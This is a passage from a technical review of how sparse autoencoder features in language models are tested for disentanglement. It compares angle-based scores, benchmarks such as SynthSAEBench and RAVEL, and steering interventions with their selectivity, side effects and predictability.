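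The one-dimensional gender subspace passed both tests. Profession was hard to predict from it, and removing it did not make profession harder to predict from what remained. The larger profession subspace failed. It partly predicted gender, and removing the version found by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, made gender harder to predict from what remained. The two subspaces therefore overlap, but the tests on the gender subspace did not detect the overlap because a single number can hardly distinguish 28 professions, and removing one dimension rarely destroys much information about anything else.

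Pairwise cosines can also miss an overlap between a direction and a subspace. Suppose 25 perpendicular directions span the profession subspace, and the gender direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each. Every pair looks almost perpendicular, but the squared cosines add up to 25 × 0.04 = 1, so the gender direction lies entirely within the profession subspace.

Naowarat and colleagues also found that a concept may not have a unique subspace. The subspaces from LEACE and an ordinary linear classifier differed but predicted the concept equally well, and much of the information about the concept lay outside the classifier's subspace. The angle between two concepts can therefore depend on the method used to estimate their directions.

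### Comparing directions with known ones

The most direct check is to build activations from known directions and see whether an SAE recovers the directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 features are active on average. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model.

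The benchmark's main score for directions is a version of MCC that pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction to maximize the average absolute cosine of the pairs. The MCC described earlier compares the values of features and factors instead. *Uniqueness* is the number of distinct true features that are the best match for at least one SAE feature, divided by the number of SAE features. It falls when several SAE features have the same best match.

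This MCC is also above zero for random directions, since each has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 true directions. MCC can also be high despite absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the matched cosines are 1, 0.71, 1 and 1, which gives an MCC of 0.93, even though one SAE feature is inactive on a fifth of the inputs where it should be active. The benchmark therefore also uses F1 to score whether each SAE feature is active on the right inputs. F1 accounts for both missed inputs and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect match.

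None of the five types of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and an F1 of up to 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with the true labels, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which select features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor scores for both directions and activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but their MCC fell.

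The true feature directions in the benchmark are random vectors, adjusted to be as close to perpendicular as possible, even for a general feature and its more specific versions. The benchmark can therefore test whether an SAE finds nearly perpendicular directions, but not how it handles related concepts whose true directions are similar.

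## Testing independence by changing one feature at a time

In an intervention test, researchers change one feature while the model runs and record the effect on the output. The feature passes if only the intended property changes. Factor-based scores, co-activation counts and angles, by contrast, describe the model without changing anything in it.

For an SAE feature, the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on an input and compute the SAE features at one layer.
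2. Change the value of one feature. *Steering* raises it or fixes it at a high value, *ablation* sets it to zero, and *patching* replaces it with its value on another input.
3. Add the difference to the model's activation and run the remaining layers. If the feature goes from 1 to 4, the activation moves by three times the feature's decoder direction.
4. Measure the change in the property that the feature should control, and in every other property of interest.

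Earlier work on disentanglement also used interventions. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) introduced the interventional robustness score (IRS), which uses changes to the factors to test how the encoder computes its features. Changing the features themselves also tests how the later layers use them.

### Changing a city's country and nothing else

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this kind of test that uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes, including country, language and continent. A candidate feature for an attribute can be a single number or a group of numbers.

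Suppose the candidate is a feature for continent. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value on the prompt "Tokyo is a large city". The model's completion should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same replacement, the completion of "People in Paris speak" should still be "French".

The *cause* score is the share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the second city's value. The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about another attribute whose answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

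$$\mathrm{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{Cause}+\mathrm{Iso}).$$

If the continent changes in 80% of cases (the cause score) and the other answers stay the same in 60% (the isolation score), the overall score is their average, 0.7. A feature that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so it gets 0.5, as does a feature that transfers everything about the city, with a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Only the part of a score above 0.5 is therefore evidence of disentanglement, and the two components are more useful than their average.

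Related attributes complicate the isolation score. For example, a city's country determines its continent. If a model computes the continent from the country, then changing a perfect country feature from France to Japan will also change Paris's continent to Asia, and the benchmark counts this as a failure. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model, in which case no feature could get a perfect score on both components.

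They tested several methods on the language model Llama 2 7B, including an SAE with 16,384 features. The best method looks for features spread over many neurons, and they had trained it directly to satisfy both goals. They caution that their SAE results also reflect imperfect reconstruction, because converting an activation to SAE features and back alters it even if nobody changes a feature. Later studies avoid this problem by adding the reconstruction error back.

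### Comparing SAE edits with edits based on labels

A low score could mean that the SAE is poor or that the edit can't be made cleanly at all. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) separates these cases by building a second set of features from labels and comparing the SAE's features against it.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. The labelled feature for "the name that appears once is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. To change that name from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's feature vector from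 the activation and adds Mike's.

*Edit accuracy* is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a real sentence about Mike. For an SAE, a search finds the one active feature to remove and the one feature to add that bring the result closest to that real activation. The SAE does not need a feature for Mary, as long as some combination of features has the same effect.

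Accurate edits alone would not show that features are disentangled. Makelov and colleagues describe an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of the three attributes, about 100,000 features. Swapping one feature for another can make any edit, but each swap replaces the entire representation. They therefore also measure how much of the activation an edit removes. If two active features contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1) to the reconstruction, they account for 90% and 10% of it, so removing the first is a large edit.

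SAEs of the basic ReLU design did markedly worse than the labelled features. Two newer designs, *gated* and *Top-K* SAEs, were competitive with them (a Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest features on each input). These SAEs were trained on sentences of exactly this type. Basic SAEs trained on general text did even worse, so the good results may not hold for the SAEs that researchers normally use. The benchmark also requires knowing which attributes the model uses for the task. Earlier work had identified the three that GPT-2 small uses here, but nobody has done this for most tasks.

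### High disentanglement scores, poor steering

Mueller and colleagues made the most direct comparison between factor-based scores and interventions. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One science sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings."

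The researchers could also control how often two concept values occurred together. In the main experiments, they varied the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1 in the data used to train the SAEs. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed the same throughout. They trained four types of SAE: ReLU, Top-K, SpADE (which compares activations by distance) and the *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE), which learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

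For comparison, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples to predict a concept from the model's activations. Probes had a much higher MCC than any SAE. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.5.

The DCI-ES scores were more encouraging. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, so most features followed a single concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier limited to a fixed number of SAE features improved noticeably as that limit rose to about ten, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

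Ordinary SAE training does little to keep a concept in one feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *C2R* that the sparsity penalty applies to each input separately. An SAE can therefore use one feature for algebra and another for geometry without incurring a larger penalty than it would with a single mathematics feature. This splitting explains the low completeness, but it gives no reason to expect steering the algebra feature to change anything outside mathematics. Mueller and colleagues expected, based on the DCI-ES results, that steering would affect only the intended concept.

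To test this, they chose a feature for each of the eleven concept values. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a probe's output with respect to that feature, and picked the feature with the highest average product. They used this method rather than picking the feature that correlated best with the label, because earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. They then set each chosen feature to five times its maximum value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts had changed.

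Two ratios summarise the results. *Steering selectivity* describes a feature. It divides the effect on the feature's own concept by the sum of its effects on the others:

$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_i \log p(z_j)|}.$$

*Steering independence* describes a concept. It divides the effect of the concept's own feature by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features have on it:

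$$I_i=\frac{|\Delta_i \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j \log p(z_i)|}.$$

Here Δᵢ is the change caused by steering the feature for concept value zᵢ, and p is the probability that the probe assigns. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, because a text that becomes more scientific must become less like news or fantasy. Neither ratio has an upper limit. If a feature changes its own concept by 2 and the others by 0.5 in total, its selectivity is 4.

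The table shows the averages. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data. Some features and concepts did much better than average. The highest selectivity for each SAE and model ranged from 0.61 to 2.74, and the highest independence from 0.29 to 1.41.

| SAE | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma 2 2B |
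|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

These averages are low partly because the sums cover seven to nine other values. A science feature that moved its own concept and all seven others by the same amount would have a selectivity of 1/7, or 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.30, each unrelated value moves on average about half as much as the intended one. That is still substantial interference from features that scored as highly disentangled on DCI-ES.

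Correlated training data does not explain this result, since the averages at a correlation of 0.9 were similar to or higher than those at 0.1. The largest average, 0.62, is high in large part because one feature had a selectivity of 2.74. SSAEs were trained on the last layer and the other types on a middle layer, so differences between the types could partly reflect the choice of layer.

In one example, Gemma 2 2B without steering continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying pencils for children. With the science feature of a Top-K SAE turned up, it wrote about a girl with a congenital heart defect. The new text is more scientific but also much sadder.

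### Effects that add up can still be entangled

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call two features *disjoint* if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the separate effects. The sums closely predicted the actual changes in log-odds, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. The lowest values came from ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

Each feature can nevertheless move both concepts, as in this made-up example:

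| Steered feature | Change in log-odds of science | Change in log-odds of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Both | +2.6 | +2.3 |

The bottom row is exactly the sum of the two rows above it, so the features are disjoint. They are not independent, because raising the science feature also makes the text more positive. Because the effects add, a designer who knows all four numbers can cancel this side effect. If the effects also scale with the size of the change, raising the science feature by one unit and lowering the sentiment feature by 0.53 units leaves sentiment unchanged and still raises science by about 1.7.

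Mueller and colleagues conclude from the additive effects that each feature acts on its own subspace of the model's activations, but features that overlap can also have additive effects. If the rest of the network responds almost linearly, the effects of any two features add up, even if both have the same decoder direction. For example, two identical features that each raise the log-odds of science by 1 will together raise them by 2. An R² near 1 therefore rules out interactions between features but not overlap.

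The choice of log-odds also matters here because effects that add in log-odds may not add in probability. Suppose the probability of science starts at 0.5 and two features each add 2 to its log-odds. Steering either feature alone raises the probability to 0.88. Adding both increases to 0.5 would give 1.26, which is impossible, while the probability after steering both is 0.98.

### A matching direction that is never active

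Researchers usually judge whether an SAE has found a known feature by the angle between the SAE direction and the known one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether SAE features that match known ones by angle also work under intervention. Bal used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Bal trained two Top-K SAEs on this network, a good one with four active features per input and a degraded one with 13, and paired each of the 22 features with the SAE feature closest in direction.

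For each pair, Bal presented inputs that contained only the known feature, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and computed the *specificity*, which is the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the other outputs. The median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and exactly 0 for the degraded one. Across both SAEs, the correlation between a pair's cosine similarity and the logarithm of its specificity was 0.66.

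In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features were never active when the known feature was present, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Comparing directions doesn't detect this because it tests only the decoder, while the encoder determines when a feature is active. Bal's abstract describes these as 77% of the features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90, which is an overstatement because on average only about a tenth of the matches in SAEs with this setting passed that threshold.

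The figures also changed a lot when Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter control over randomness. The medians, now counting only matches above the threshold, became 133.8 and 68.3. In the supposedly degraded SAE, 18 of 22 features now passed, and three of those were never active. Among active features, the correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the other. A closer match therefore tends to mean a more specific effect, but this relationship is weaker in the supposedly degraded SAE, where a check matters most.

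Even the good SAE had two features that were never active despite cosines above 0.999. The toy network stored some pairs of known features in opposite directions, and the SAE covered each pair with one feature. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, that feature is active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other. Forcing it to a negative value still produced the other member, with a specificity of 310 in one case. Ablation and steering can thus give opposite results for the same feature, because a feature that is useless for detecting a concept can still be effective for producing it.

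Effects were far less specific in a real model. Bal checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those was never active. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, which is close to what Mueller and colleagues found once the scales are matched. Specificity divides by the average of the other effects and selectivity by their sum, so a selectivity of 0.30 with seven other values corresponds to a specificity of 2.1.

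### Can one predict side effects without intervening?

Counts and angles take less computation than interventions, but they may not predict an intervention's results. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on how activations and outputs vary together cannot guarantee such predictions.

Suppose, for example, that two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every input, and the output always equals their shared value. The model could be computing h₁, h₂ or 2h₁ − h₂, and no amount of ordinary data would distinguish these. Correlations, co-activation counts and probe weights would be the same in all three cases. But raising h₁ alone by 1 would change the output by 1, 0 or 2, respectively.

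The gradient of the output does distinguish them, because it comes from the model itself. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a linear probe on four combinations of language model and SAE. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. The probe did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the probe used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change from ablating a feature active only at earlier positions.

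In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method had ranked first for this task barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The example was selected after the results were known, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

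The proof rules out a guarantee, but side effects may still be partly predictable in practice, especially from measures that use the model's weights. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 SAE features in each of four language models. For each feature, Duan added its decoder direction once to the activation at the last token and measured two things over a range of texts:

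- *Stability* is the average cosine between the change in the model's output scores on one text and the average change over all texts. It is 1 if steering always pushes the output the same way.
- *Collateral* is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05. Some comparisons divide it by the size of the effect on the output, since a stronger push naturally moves more features.

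A regression then predicted both from measurements made before steering. These included the angles between decoder directions, firing rates, co-activation and the *direct-logit footprint*, which is the effect a decoder direction would have if it went straight to the output layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values for held-out features. "All" includes every measurement except the strength of a feature's activations. Duan reports no comparable co-activation figures for Llama in the main comparison.

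| Model | Stability, geometry | Stability, co-activation | Stability, all | Collateral, geometry | Collateral, co-activation | Collateral, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | 0.54 | – | 0.63 |

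In most cases, geometry was a moderate predictor of how many other features moved, and co-activation was a weak one. In GPT-2 small, features whose directions were close to those of other features tended to move more features in the later layer, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best single predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one can't be assumed to work on another. In Llama, decoder directions also differ in length, and a longer direction produces a larger change. This alone may explain some of the success in predicting Llama's raw collateral counts.

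Duan then used the predictions to choose features. The next table compares features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted to steer badly, using new texts and 25 to 32 features per group. Collateral is measured per unit of effect, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
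| GPT-2 small | 0.61* | 0.54 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43* | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21* | 0.28 |

The selected features did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small, and the collateral result there was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Llama had the largest relative reduction in collateral, about a quarter. Measures that are easy to compute can therefore help narrow down which features to test, but they cannot replace the test. Duan also counts movement in other SAE features as collateral, and those features may not correspond to concepts that anyone cares about.

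### Strength, unnatural activations and the choice of effects

The result of an intervention depends on its strength. In GPT-2 small, Duan's cleaner features had smaller collateral effects than the others at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage faded at 2. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their maximum in most of their experiments, which could make features look less selective than they are at normal values. Their ratios use log probabilities, and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the probability of science starts at 0.25, its log can rise by at most 1.39. The probability of positive sentiment can fall from 0.33 to 0.03, which lowers its log by 2.4, and it can fall further at higher strengths. Plotting both effects over a range of strengths would be more informative than reporting one ratio.

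Strong interventions also produce activations that no real text would. Huang and colleagues point out that this is true of most conceivable interventions, so they only use values that a feature has on another real input. The combination may still be unnatural, because the model is never given a text about a Paris that lies in Asia.

Guo and colleagues measured how far steering moves activations away from observed ones, and found that almost all of the change lay outside the directions in which their inputs varied. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, so in a space of thousands, nearly any direction would lie mostly outside that span.

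Unnatural activations matter especially when a probe is used to measure changes in the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe predicted its own concept accurately and the others no better than chance, which is good evidence that the probes do not confuse concepts on ordinary sentences. But this check does not show what a probe's output means for an activation unlike any it was trained on, so some of the apparent change in sentiment might never appear in the generated text. Having people or another model label the steered texts would show whether it does.

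A test also cannot detect effects that nobody measures, and four labelled concepts cover only a small part of what can vary in real text. A science feature that did not change voice, tense or sentiment would get an excellent selectivity score even if it also made the text more formal or switched it to German.

A side effect can also arise in the layers after the feature, even if the feature itself represents only one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and sometimes opposes the intended direction, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on how the rest of the network processes the change. For example, if a model has learned that scientific writing is usually neutral in tone, turning up a feature that represents only science would also make the text more neutral, just as changing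 the country can change the continent. The intervention shows that the two concepts are linked somewhere between the feature and the output, but not whether the link is in the feature or in later layers.
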